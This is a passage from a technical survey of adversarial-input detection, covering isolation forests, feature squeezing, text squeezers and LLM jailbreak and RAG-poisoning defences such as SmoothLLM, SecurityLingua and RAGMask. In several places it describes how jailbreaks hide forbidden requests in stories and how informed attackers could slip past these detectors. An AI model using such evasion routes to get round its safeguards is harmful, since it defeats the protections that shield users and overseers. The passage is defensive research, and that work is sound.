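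A classifier's output probabilities are a more compact description of an image. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2022) fitted an isolation forest to a classifier's probabilities for normal validation images. They were studying ordinary out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, so the outliers were photographs of other subjects, not attacks. They trained classifiers on five datasets and tested each with six sets of OOD images.

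Diers and Pigorsch also tried gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It needs labelled examples of both normal images and outliers, so they used photographs of food as the outliers for training and other images for testing. The table gives the average AUROCs. "Top confidence" uses the classifier's highest probability as the score.

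| Normal images | Classes | Top confidence | Isolation forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Cassava leaves | 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Cars | 196 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| **Average** | | **0.85** | **0.85** | **0.92** |

On average, the forest did no better than top confidence. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, it also accepted 56% of the foreign ones, compared with 51% for top confidence and 25% for supervised gradient boosting. Gradient boosting's lead comes almost entirely from CIFAR-100 and the cars.

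The poor result on CIFAR-100 may come from the assumption that anomalies are few. A subsample of 256 contains only two or three images from each of the 100 classes. If the classifier confidently assigns a normal image to one class, its output for that class is high while almost all the other images have values near zero, so a few cuts can isolate it. An unfamiliar image with low outputs for every class is closer to the other images and takes more cuts to isolate. This can't be the whole explanation, because the forest beat top confidence on the cars, which have even more classes.

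Output probabilities alone are also a weak signal of attack. In earlier tests, repeated gradient attacks could make the classifier as confident in a wrong answer as it was on an easy, legitimate image.

*On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbation* (2018) describes each image by its Lyapunov exponents, a measure from chaos theory of how quickly neighbouring paths move apart. The isolation forest was trained on 200 legitimate images. It flagged all 100 adversarial images in the test set, but also 33 of the 200 legitimate ones, a false positive rate of 16.5%.

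### AEAE: an isolation forest with a squeezing signal

*Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes AEAE, a detector that reduces each image to two numbers. It uses a small autoencoder like MagNet's to rebuild the image $x$ as $a(x)$.

The first number is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between $x$ and $a(x)$. It should be large when an attack has changed the image a lot.

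The second number measures how much the classifier's output changes after reconstruction. This is feature squeezing with the autoencoder as the squeezer, except that for CIFAR-10 the detector uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in place of the $L_1$ distance:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i g(x)_i \,\ln \frac{g(x)_i}{g(a(x))_i}.$$

If reconstruction changed the probabilities in the earlier cat example as the median filter did, the altered cat's would go from (0.05, 0.92, 0.03) to (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), a divergence of 1.88. The unaltered cat's divergence would be 0.10. Liu and colleagues found the divergence uninformative on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so for those images the second number is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it does not.

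An isolation forest of 100 trees then learns from 400 legitimate images which pairs of numbers are normal, without needing any adversarial images. The forest takes only 0.0003 of the 0.197 seconds spent on a CIFAR-10 image.

Liu and colleagues plotted the reconstruction errors and KL values for each attack. Images attacked with PGD had reconstruction errors far outside the normal range, but their KL values were as small as those of legitimate images. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the errors were normal and most of the KL values were high. KL values, like feature squeezing, are therefore better at detecting Carlini and Wagner's attack than PGD, while reconstruction error can detect the strong iterative attacks that squeezing misses.

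Both kinds of attack are therefore unusual on one axis and ordinary on the other. Hariri and colleagues found that a standard forest gives misleadingly low scores to such points. This distortion did not visibly hurt detection of PGD images, whose errors were extreme, but it may have made the forest miss some of Carlini and Wagner's images. An extended forest would be a natural remedy.

### How well AEAE works

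The main CIFAR-10 test used 100 legitimate images and attacked versions of them. AEAE caught every image from FGSM, BIM and PGD, 83% of those from DeepFool, and between 79% and 85% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, depending on the setting. The false positive rate was about 10%. FGSM, BIM and PGD could change each pixel by 0.1 to 0.3, or 26 to 77 brightness levels. That is far above the eight levels that Azizmalayeri and colleagues treated as invisible to people, so catching all of these images is weak evidence that AEAE can detect subtle attacks.

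A second comparison on CIFAR-10 used smaller changes. Each cell in the table below gives the figure for a setting of 8 brightness levels, then the figure for 16. NIC is a detector that trains an extra model for each layer of the classifier, also without adversarial images.

| Attack | AEAE | NIC | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% / 100% | 44% / 58% | 29% / 35% |
| BIM | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 8.7% / 0.3% |
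| PGD | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 8.2% / 0.2% |
| DeepFool | 86% | 85% | 39% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 84% / 81% | 75% / 71% | 68% / 44% |
| **Average** | **94.6%** | **81.5%** | **26.0%** |
| False positive rate | 10.0% | 10.1% | 5.1% |

The paper gives AEAE's average as 95.57% in one place and 95.70% in another, but the nine rates average 94.6%.

AEAE had twice the false positive rate of feature squeezing, so their averages are not directly comparable. The feature squeezing figures also match those from Aldahdooh and colleagues' larger retest, which used different test images. But neither the false positive rates nor the test images could plausibly explain the gap on BIM and PGD, where feature squeezing caught fewer than 10% of images and AEAE caught all of them. NIC is easier to compare with AEAE because their false positive rates are almost the same. Most of AEAE's lead over NIC comes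 from FGSM.

A false positive rate of 10% is also high in absolute terms. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs, AEAE would wrongly flag about 9,990 legitimate images, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The 10% estimate is rough. If it comes from 10 false alarms among 100 images, the true rate could be from about 5% to 18%.

On ImageNet, AEAE caught just over 81% of attacks on average. It caught nearly all FGSM and PGD images but fewer from the other attacks: 64% to 66% from BIM, 61% from DeepFool and 60% to 84% from Carlini and Wagner's attack. Liu and colleagues call this a significant improvement on the original ImageNet results for feature squeezing.

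The false positives weaken that claim. For ImageNet, the paper reports precision, the share of alarms that are correct, instead of a false positive rate. With 50 legitimate images in the test, a precision of 78% at full detection means 14 false alarms, or 28%. The figures for Carlini and Wagner's attack give 23 false alarms, or 46%. Feature squeezing had a false positive rate of 8.33% on ImageNet and did about as well on BIM, although against much smaller changes. Reducing the second number to 0 or 1 probably hurts AEAE here. The ImageNet classifier is right only about 70% of the time, so reconstruction is likely to change its label for many legitimate images, and the second number is the same whether the label changes narrowly or decisively.

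### What an informed attacker would have to do

Liu and colleagues tested only static attackers, although these attackers had full access to the classifier. An adaptive attacker would have to fool the classifier while keeping both numbers within their normal ranges.

The forest itself is a small obstacle to an attacker, who can target the two numbers it receives instead. The forest's score jumps when a point crosses a cut, so it has no useful gradient, but on CIFAR-10 both numbers come from neural networks and have gradients. Carlini and Wagner's attack already leaves the reconstruction error in the normal range, so the attacker only has to control the change in the classifier's output. The informed attacker in He et al. met a similar condition against feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 with very small changes to the images.

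Tramèr's plausibility check gives another reason for caution. In its worst result at 16 brightness levels, AEAE misses 19% of attacks. Subtracting those, the 10% false positives and the classifier's 5% error rate from 100% leaves a robust accuracy of 66%. If that held against every attack of that size, it would imply a classifier with 66% accuracy against changes of eight levels, close to the 66.6% that Palumbo and colleagues gave for the best earlier defence. AEAE is unlikely to have matched the best robust models of its time, because its autoencoder has about 40,000 parameters and wasn't trained against attacks. Its detection rates would probably fall if the attacker took the two numbers into account.

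## Can the inputs of a text model be squeezed?

Feature squeezing and AEAE both depend on coarsening an image slightly without changing what it shows. Text is harder to coarsen because words, unlike pixel values, have no order and so can't be rounded. Rounding a pixel value from 0.58 to 0.60 leaves an image almost the same, but replacing "best" with "worst" reverses the meaning of a film review. A text squeezer therefore has to merge, replace or remove whole items without changing what a legitimate text says.

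Xu and colleagues expected their method to work beyond images and pointed to two existing defences. One lowers the sampling rate of audio to counter malicious voice commands. The other corrects the spelling of messages before they reach a detector of toxic text. Spelling correction suits feature squeezing because it maps many misspellings to one word and leaves correct text unchanged, but it has no effect on attacks that use correctly spelled words.

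### Merging similar tokens

An early attempt to squeeze sequences came from malware detection. In *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that detect malware from a program's API calls, the requests it makes to the operating system while running. These calls are as discrete as words. The Windows calls HttpSendRequestA and HttpSendRequestW do the same job, but malware commonly uses the first, so an attacker may switch to the second to make the malware look harmless.

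Their method, sequence squeezing, replaces such near-duplicates with a single call:

1. Compute a vector of 32 numbers for each of the 314 calls, so that calls used in similar contexts get nearby vectors.
2. Merge the two closest vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$ into their weighted average, $\frac{n_i w_i + n_j w_j}{n_i + n_j}$, where $n_i$ and $n_j$ count the calls already merged into each. Repeat until 157 groups remain.
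3. In each group, find the call closest to the average and substitute it for all the others. Because the substitute is a real call, the classifier needs no retraining.
4. Run the classifier on the original and squeezed sequences, and flag the program if the two confidence scores differ by more than 0.18. This was the largest difference for any sequence in the training data.

The attacks inserted extra calls into the malware's sequence, and without a defence nearly all of them succeeded. Rosenberg and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the defence flagged the altered program or the classifier still labelled it malicious. Sequence squeezing stopped 87% of attacks that used full knowledge of the classifier, but only 49% of attacks built on a substitute model. The researchers suggest that attacks which transfer between models may insert calls closer in meaning to the original ones, so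 merging similar calls alters the sequence less.

An adaptive attacker used only calls from the squeezed vocabulary and attacked the original and squeezed sequences together, for up to ten rounds. Sequence squeezing stopped 39% of attacks by this attacker, the best result among the defences tested.

The cost on unaltered programs was small. The false positive rate rose from 0.89% to 0.99%, and accuracy fell from 91.8% to 90.8%.

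Squeezing the vocabulary to a third of its original size merged unrelated calls and lowered accuracy by 7%, while keeping two thirds of it let more attacks through. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the algorithm to work on natural language but left that test for later. Words would probably be harder to merge safely than calls. A language has many thousands of them, and vectors based on context often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together because people use them in similar sentences.

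### Replacing rare words

The closest counterpart to feature squeezing for ordinary text is replacing rare words with more common ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer synonyms. In film reviews altered by PWWS, a word-substitution attack similar to TextFooler, the new words were typically about 12 times rarer in the training data than the words they replaced.

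Their detector looks up near-synonyms for every word below a chosen frequency and substitutes the most common one. It then compares the classifier's confidence in its original label $y$ before and after the substitution, and flags the text $X$ if

$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma,$$

where $X'$ is the rewritten text and $\gamma$ is the threshold. Mozes and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a romantic comedy "smart" and "sweet". The attack changed these words to "impertinent" and "odoriferous", and the classifier labelled the review negative with 56.3% confidence. The detector put the original words back, which made the classifier 99.9% confident that the review was positive. Confidence in the negative label therefore fell by about 0.56.

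The detector was tested on RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, using full film reviews (IMDb) and single sentences from reviews (SST-2). The "Genetic" attack evolves a set of altered texts over many rounds.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after substitution | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Genetic | 47.7% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 9.3% |
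| IMDb | PWWS | 41.0% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 9.3% |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 40.8% | 61.7% | 57.0% | 11.4% |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 57.4% | 78.2% | 65.6% | 11.4% |

The substitutions lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered text by only 0.2 points on IMDb and 1.8 points on SST-2, so this squeezer largely preserves the meaning of legitimate texts. But the false positive rates are about twice the 5% that Xu and colleagues aimed for on images. Mozes and colleagues also used texts altered by a simpler substitution attack to choose which words counted as rare, so the detector depends partly on attack data.

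An informed attacker could use only substitutes that are as common as the original words. In preliminary tests, Mozes and colleagues found that this restriction made the attacks much less effective, because it left fewer candidates. They did not report how well the detector caught the attacks that still worked.

The method also depends on attackers choosing odd words. "Odoriferous" describes a comedy poorly, which supports Hauser and colleagues' view that many substitution attacks fail to preserve meaning. This squeezer has very little to replace in a jailbreak written in everyday language.

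### Masking words and measuring the embedding

Removing a word avoids having to find a safe synonym for it. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) hide one important word at a time and measure how far the text's embedding moves. They expect the embeddings of attacked texts to move farther because such texts lie close to the boundary between two labels.

The embedding $e(T)$ of a text $T$ is the average of the vectors in the classifier's last layer. GPS ranks the words by how strongly the classifier's error responds to each one, using the same kind of gradient that an attacker would use. It then replaces each of the top 20 words in turn with a mask, a placeholder that the model already knows from its training. For word $k$, the sensitivity is

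$$s_k = 1 - \cos\big(e(T),\, e(T_{-k})\big),$$

where $T_{-k}$ is the text with that word masked. A small neural network takes the sensitivities and importance scores, in the order of the words, and labels the text as attacked or normal.

Masking a word moved the embedding by an average of 0.014 in normal texts and 0.028 in attacked ones. The ratio was almost the same when Tuck and Verma masked random words, so attacked texts seem to be less stable throughout, not just at the words that matter most to the classifier. Masking important words still detected attacks considerably better than masking random ones.

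The experiments covered three datasets (IMDb, Yelp reviews and AG News articles), two classifiers and three attacks. BERT-Attack uses a language model to propose substitutes that fit the context, and DeepWordBug introduces misspellings. The table shows the published accuracies averaged over datasets and classifiers. TextShield combines several gradient-based importance scores, and the sharpness method measures how steeply the classifier's error rises around the input.

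| Attack | GPS, important words | GPS, random words | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 83% | 71% | 81% | 85% |
| TextFooler | 89% | 78% | 86% | 87% |
| DeepWordBug | 93% | 83% | 85% | 85% |

Tuck and Verma summarise GPS's accuracy as above 85%, but it was lower in 5 of the 18 combinations, with a minimum of 75.5% on IMDb. All five used BERT-Attack, the attack whose substitutes fit their context best.

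Unlike an image squeezer with a threshold set on normal data, GPS must be trained on labelled attacks. It often worked on types of attack that were not in its training data. When trained on TextFooler, it reached an F1 score of 0.92 on DeepWordBug. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) But a detector trained on DeepWordBug scored only 0.65 on BERT-Attack, compared with 0.94 on DeepWordBug itself.

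Half of the test texts were attacks, and the average accuracy across all 18 combinations was 88.5%. If the errors were split evenly between attacks and clean texts, the false positive rate would be 11.5%, slightly higher than AEAE's on images. All three attacks targeted only the classifier and did not try to keep the embedding stable.

Masking can also protect retrieval-augmented generation, which uses embeddings to find documents relevant to a query. An attacker who plants a poisoned document often adds a few words that pull its embedding towards the expected query. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) mask one short segment of each retrieved document at a time and recompute the document's similarity to the query. If the similarity falls by more than a set amount, they delete the segment. They then rerank the documents, so one that depended on its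 planted words drops down the list.

RAGMask corrects the ranking without flagging the document, although the size of the drop in similarity after masking could serve as an anomaly score. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that RAGMask made attacks less successful across four retrieval models and four kinds of attack. But a legitimate document may also be relevant because of one sentence, such as the one that answers the question. Masking that sentence lowers the similarity too, so the cut-off has to separate drops caused by planted text from those caused by genuinely relevant text.

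### Rewriting whole prompts

By 2023, researchers were also defending chatbots by rewriting the whole prompt. A paraphrase keeps the request but changes the wording, which should break an attack that depends on an exact string of characters. SmoothLLM, introduced by Robey and colleagues that year, randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the model's answers. This resembles feature squeezing with a random squeezer, but it aims to produce a safer answer rather than detect the attack.

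Paraphrasing is of limited use against an attack that works through its meaning. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested a retrieval defence that rewrites each document with a large language model. It helped against gradient-based attacks, whose strings are usually gibberish. They warn that paraphrasing queries, a related defence, often fails against stronger attacks and with retrieval models that recognise the same meaning in different words. A good semantic embedding should barely move when someone paraphrases the text, so this squeezer can reveal less as embeddings improve.

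*SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) shortens the prompt instead. Many jailbreaks bury a forbidden request in a long story, so the researchers trained a small language model to identify which words express the user's intention. The model gives each word a probability of being worth keeping and drops words below 0.5. One example prompt asks the chatbot to play a trader in a dystopian detective novel where selling forbidden goods is ethical. The compressed version is just a request to "devise a theoretical plan for selling these illegal goods online".

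SecurityLingua places this short version in the system prompt, the instructions that the chatbot receives before the user's message, and leaves the original message intact. The chatbot can then use its own safety training to respond to a plain request. The compressor was trained on about 221,000 pairs of long and short prompts, nearly half of them malicious, so it depends heavily on examples of known jailbreaks.

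Li and colleagues compared several defences on the chatbots Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Erase-and-check removes parts of the prompt and has another model check what remains. The last column gives GPT-4's average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, as a measure of how much each defence interferes with ordinary use.

| Defence | Average attack success | Extra tokens per prompt | GPT-4 score |
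|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | – | 69.7 |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 4,260 | 58.0 |
| Erase-and-check | 4% | about 9,000 | 69.3 |
| SecurityLingua | 1% | 32 | 72.0 |

SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in the prompt, worked much better against some attacks than others. On GPT-3.5, it cut the success rate of GCG, which appends a string found with gradients, from 47% to 0%. On GPT-4, it cut the success rate of an attack that combines a written prompt with random search only from 78% to 56%. It also greatly reduced performance in ordinary use, and Li and colleagues suspect that the random changes garbled some questions.

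SecurityLingua had the best results, but it was tested on attacks from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that predates it, so none of them was designed to mislead the compressor. An informed attacker could try to write a story that makes the compressor extract a harmless intention. The averages also include a set of handwritten jailbreaks that never succeeded, even without a defence.

None of these defences compares outputs as feature squeezing does. A detector built on SecurityLingua could send the original and compressed prompts to the chatbot separately, and raise an alarm if the chatbot answered the original but refused the compressed version. Li and colleagues did not test this. Such a detector would catch a harmful request whose disguise is removed by compression, but not a plainly worded one that the chatbot already answers, because compression would leave both the request and the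 answer much the same.

### Rounding numbers that the model receives as text

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) applied the same squeezer to a conventional classifier and to language models, all of which look for intrusions in records of network traffic. Each record lists numbers such as the bytes sent and the duration of the connection. The conventional classifier, LightGBM, uses these numbers directly in a large set of decision trees, while the language models receive them written out in a prompt.

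Li scaled every feature from 0 to 1 and let the attacker alter only features the sender controls. The squeezer rounded these features to the nearest 0.05. The attacks came from a separate model. Their success rate is the share of correctly classified records that became misclassified.

| Classifier | Dataset | Largest change per feature | Effect of rounding on attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | RT-IoT2022 | 0.05 | down 60% (0.148 to 0.059) |
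| LightGBM | HIKARI-2021 | 0.05 | down 57% (0.405 to 0.174) |
| Gemma2-9B | RT-IoT2022 | 0.05 | down 6.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | RT-IoT2022 | 0.15 | down 12.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B | HIKARI-2021 | 0.05 | up 14% (0.396 to 0.452) |
| LLaMA3-8B | HIKARI-2021 | 0.15 | down 2% |

The HIKARI results are the easiest to compare because the attack succeeded about 40% of the time against both classifiers before rounding. The same rounding more than halved the attack's success rate against LightGBM but didn't help LLaMA3-8B.

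Li's explanation starts with decision trees, which check whether a feature is above a cut-off such as 0.51. An attacker can cross that cut-off by raising the feature from 0.50 to 0.52, but rounding to the nearest 0.05 returns it to 0.50. A language model has no such fixed cut-offs on the numbers. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments, and a small numerical change can alter several of them.

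For example, if a byte count runs up to 100,000, the rounding step is 5,000 bytes. Rounding turns 7,400 into 5,000 and 7,600 into 10,000, so two similar records now contain quite different strings. Li also suggests that a change to one feature can affect how the language model processes all the others, whereas a tree keeps the effects more separate. Testing these hypotheses would require training a language model's architecture to take the numbers directly, without turning them into text.

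Li calls the experiment preliminary. It covers only two language models, with three random seeds each. The rise of 0.056 for LLaMA3-8B may be noise, because it is smaller than the spread of 0.079 across seeds and attack strengths that Li reports for a similar attack on that model.

In the same study, Li also rounded altered features such as packet counts to whole numbers, to check whether unrealistic fractions had made the attacks look stronger than they were. Rounding hardly affected attack success for small changes but cut it by 22% to 26% for large ones. Rounding may therefore help a language model resist attacks when it removes values that could not occur in real traffic, such as a fraction of a packet.

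Li measured only whether rounding prevented misclassification, not whether comparing the answers before and after rounding could reveal an attack. A detector might do better, since rounding only has to change the answer, not correct it. But if rounding changes a language model's answers erratically, it will also change them for legitimate records and raise false alarms.

### Rounding the embedding itself

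A semantic embedding is a list of ordered numbers, so a program can round it as easily as an image. In principle, this avoids the problem that words are discrete. A literature search found no detector that rounds or reduces a text's embedding and compares a model's outputs before and after, though several studies do something similar for other purposes.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) examines rounding as a way to stop people from reconstructing a text from its embedding. Storing each number in 8 bits made reconstruction much harder but left the quality of document retrieval stable on five datasets. Rounding to 8 bits therefore meets one requirement for a squeezer, which is to preserve the results for legitimate inputs.

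Rounding to 8 bits may change an embedding too little to undo an attack, which is the other requirement. If the largest number in an embedding is about four times the typical size, 8-bit rounding changes the vector's direction by a cosine distance of roughly 0.00004. In Tuck and Verma's experiments, masking one word moved the embedding of a normal text by 0.014, hundreds of times as far. An attacker who replaces several words has probably moved the embedding much further than rounding can move it back.

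Keeping only the sign of each number would be far coarser. For numbers that follow a bell curve, it would move the vector by a cosine distance of about 0.2. But it would also change the vectors of normal texts, and only an experiment could show whether it would change those of attacked texts more.

Rounding the whole model has a larger effect. In *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers*, Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues (2024) converted BERT and a smaller related model to 8-bit numbers. On the same attacked texts, the rounded versions' accuracy was on average 18.7 percentage points higher than the originals'. For PWWS attacks on film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy rose from 12.0% to 55.7%.

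The two versions of BERT must therefore have given different labels to at least 43.7% of those attacked sentences. A detector could flag such disagreements, a form of feature squeezing applied to the model instead of the input. Neshaei and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the rate of disagreement on ordinary text is unknown. Many attacks stop as soon as the label flips, so the altered text may lie just past the decision boundary, where a slight change to the model can flip the label back. An attacker who targeted the rounded model would avoid this weakness.

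Other work removes or blurs parts of the embeddings inside a model. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, take the matrix $X$ of a text's token vectors, find the direction $v_1$ that dominates it, and subtract that component:

$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^{\top}.$$

They train the classifier with this step built in and report better robustness across eight datasets. Removing more than one direction made accuracy on ordinary text fall sharply, which leaves little room for stronger squeezing of this kind. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds random noise to the token vectors of the user's message to disrupt an attack while keeping the message's meaning. Both methods aim to produce a correct or safe output, and neither flags attacks.

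RAGPart, the companion to RAGMask, coarsens document embeddings by averaging. It splits each document into fragments, embeds them separately and averages the vectors in different combinations. If three fragments are averaged in pairs and one contains the planted words, that fragment contributes half of the average in two pairs and nothing to the third. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that an attacker would need a fragment with an unusually long vector to dominate the average, and that an anomaly detector could look for such vectors.

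Feature squeezing also works only if the model's output depends on the squeezed input. A document retriever or a classifier that runs on embeddings meets this condition. A chatbot usually does not, because it processes the prompt's tokens and never receives the semantic embedding that a separate detector computes. Rounding that embedding could therefore change the detector's output but not the chatbot's answer.

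## Can an isolation forest find anomalous text from its embedding?

An isolation forest scores the embedding directly, so it can check a prompt or document before the chatbot processes it. The main difficulty is the length of the embedding. AEAE gave its forest two numbers per image, while common text embeddings have 300 to 4,096 numbers. Each tree uses only a few of them.

### How much of an embedding does a forest use?

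With the usual 256 points per tree, a path has at most 8 cuts, so a forest of 100 trees tests at most 800 of a text's coordinates, counting repeats. If the embedding has 4,096 coordinates, more than 80% of them have no effect on that text's score.

This matters most when an unusual text differs slightly from normal text in every coordinate. Take an idealised embedding with 1,024 independent coordinates, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/32. The squares of the coordinates add up to about 1, so every vector has a length close to 1, as many real embeddings do. Suppose an attack moves a vector by a distance of 0.5, spread evenly over all the coordinates. Each coordinate then moves by 0.5/32, or 1/64, which is half a standard deviation.

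Such a shift is hard to detect from one coordinate. A detector that scored texts by how far a single coordinate lies from its mean would have an AUROC of 0.54. A random cut on that coordinate has only a 9% chance of falling between the old value and the new one, because the values span about 5.6 standard deviations among 256 normal texts. Even when the cut does fall between them, the path gets shorter only if the new value is on the emptier side.

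The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the evidence from every coordinate. In this example it is

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{1024} \left(\frac{x_i}{1/32}\right)^2.$$

The squared length of a normal text's embedding averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. Shifting every coordinate by 0.5 raises the average by $0.5^2 = 0.25$ per coordinate, or 256 in total, which is more than five standard deviations. Squared length therefore separates shifted texts from normal ones with an AUROC above 0.999.

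Ordinary Euclidean distance can also detect the shift. The squared distance between two normal texts averages 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the shift adds 0.25. A forest does better than a single cut because it combines many trees, but each tree provides weak, noisy evidence.

A shift concentrated in one coordinate would also be hard for an isolation forest to detect. That coordinate would move by 16 standard deviations, and the squared Mahalanobis distance would again rise by 256. But a path of 8 cuts has less than a 1% chance of testing any given coordinate, so on average fewer than one tree in 100 would test the one that moved. The extended isolation forest cuts in random directions instead, but along a typical random direction, a shift of length 0.5 again amounts to only about half a standard deviation.

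Real embeddings differ from this example in ways that can favour either method. Their coordinates are correlated, so they provide less evidence than independent coordinates would. If all 1,024 were copies of one number, the Mahalanobis distance would do no better than a single coordinate. The defender also has to estimate about 525,000 variances and covariances, and a small sample of normal texts gives poor estimates.

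The forest works well when the shift is large compared with the normal spread. If the normal texts are about one subject and the anomaly is about another, many coordinates may move by several standard deviations, and then almost any cut can help isolate the text.

### The forest against simpler methods

*TEXT-ADBENCH* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) compared ten general-purpose anomaly detectors on text embeddings. Xiao and Fan turned eight collections of labelled texts into 12 tasks by treating some categories as normal and others as anomalous. Each detector learned from normal texts and then scored a mixture of normal and anomalous ones. They used 33 embeddings of each collection, from older word vectors to embeddings made with large language models, while an earlier benchmark, NLP-ADBench, used two.

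The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over the 12 tasks, for five of these embeddings. The one-class SVM learns a boundary around the normal data. The k-nearest-neighbour method scores a text by its distance to the third-closest normal text.

| Embedding | Coordinates | Isolation forest | One-class SVM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe (word vectors) | 300 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
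| BERT | 1,024 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| OpenAI, large | 3,072 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-3 | 4,096 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | 4,096 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The forest came last with every embedding in the table. Across all 33, it averaged 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the one-class SVM and 0.78 for nearest neighbours. Even with the best embedding for each task, it averaged 0.81, the lowest of the ten detectors, while nearest neighbours reached 0.91. More elaborate detectors based on neural networks did no better than the simple distance methods when both used their best embeddings.

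If the dimension argument is right, the forest should fall further behind nearest neighbours as embeddings get longer. The gap is 0.03 with GloVe and between 0.13 and 0.17 with the three longest embeddings. But the longer embeddings also come from better language models, which may help nearest neighbours more than the forest. OpenAI's small and large embeddings allow a closer comparison. The large one is twice as long, but the difference in the gap is modest, at about 0.13 for the small embedding and 0.16 for the large one.

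The results for ECOD, another detector in the benchmark, also suggest that length is only part of the explanation. ECOD measures how far each coordinate lies in the tail of its normal range and combines the results. It would work well in the idealised example because it uses every coordinate, but in the benchmark it averaged 0.63 across all embeddings, even lower than the forest. ECOD treats the coordinates as independent, so it may have done poorly because much of the information is in how they vary together.

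### Unusual topics are easier than unusual intentions

Most of the anomalies in this benchmark are texts on an unexpected topic, and none is a jailbreak or an injected instruction. The results vary greatly with the kind of anomaly. The next table gives averages over all 33 embeddings for nine of the tasks, with the five Wikipedia tasks combined.

| Normal texts | Anomalies | Isolation forest | One-class SVM | Nearest neighbours |
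|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category of Wikipedia entry | Four other categories | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| News of earnings and acquisitions | Other business news | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Posts to 19 newsgroups | Items for sale | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

All three methods did well when the normal texts covered a narrow subject, but they were close to chance when the normal texts came from 19 newsgroups on subjects from religion to computer hardware. Requests to a general-purpose chatbot are at least as varied as those newsgroups, so the Wikipedia results probably overstate how well detection would work on prompts. A chatbot that only handles questions about bank accounts would be a better candidate for this kind of detector.

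The film reviews show a different weakness. Positive and negative reviews cover the same subject in much the same vocabulary, and their embeddings overlap. Xiao and Fan also gave a language model 100 normal texts and asked it to score new ones directly. With this method, Mistral reached an AUROC of 0.73 on full film reviews and 0.82 on single sentences from reviews, while detectors using its embeddings scored between 0.54 and 0.56. On the other tasks, the embedding detectors usually did better. Like positive and negative reviews, harmful and harmless requests may differ more in purpose than in topic.

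Spam is the closest thing in the benchmark to an adversarial input. The forest's AUROC on spam ranged from 0.33 with GloVe embeddings, which made spam look more normal than ordinary messages, to 0.93 with embeddings from a version of LLaMA-2. With the best embedding, the forest was almost as good as nearest neighbours, which reached 0.95. But a developer needs labelled spam to find out which embedding works best, and the main attraction of outlier detection was that it didn't need examples of attacks.

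### Turning a score into a limit on false alarms

After choosing an embedding and a forest, a developer still has to set a threshold. Conformal calibration sets one with a mathematical guarantee about false alarms, regardless of how good the underlying score is.

The simplest version divides a set of benign prompts into two parts. The developer fits the forest on one part and uses it to score the $n$ prompts in the other. A new prompt $x$ then gets a p-value:

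$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of the } n \text{ prompts that score at least } s(x)}{n+1}.$$

Suppose $n$ is 999 and only four of those prompts score at least as high as the new one. The p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the new prompt is benign and comes from the same distribution as the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has only a 0.5% chance of a p-value this low. This reasoning does not depend on how the forest works or on the scores following a bell curve.

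A threshold on the p-value controls the false positive rate. Developers often care more about the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard way to control it. For $m$ new prompts and a target rate $\alpha$, the procedure sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$. It then flags the $k$ prompts with the lowest p-values.

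With 100 prompts and a target false discovery rate of 10%, flagging 20 prompts requires the twentieth-smallest p-value to be 0.02 or less. Among 100 benign prompts, about two would have a p-value that low by chance, which is 10% of the 20 flagged.

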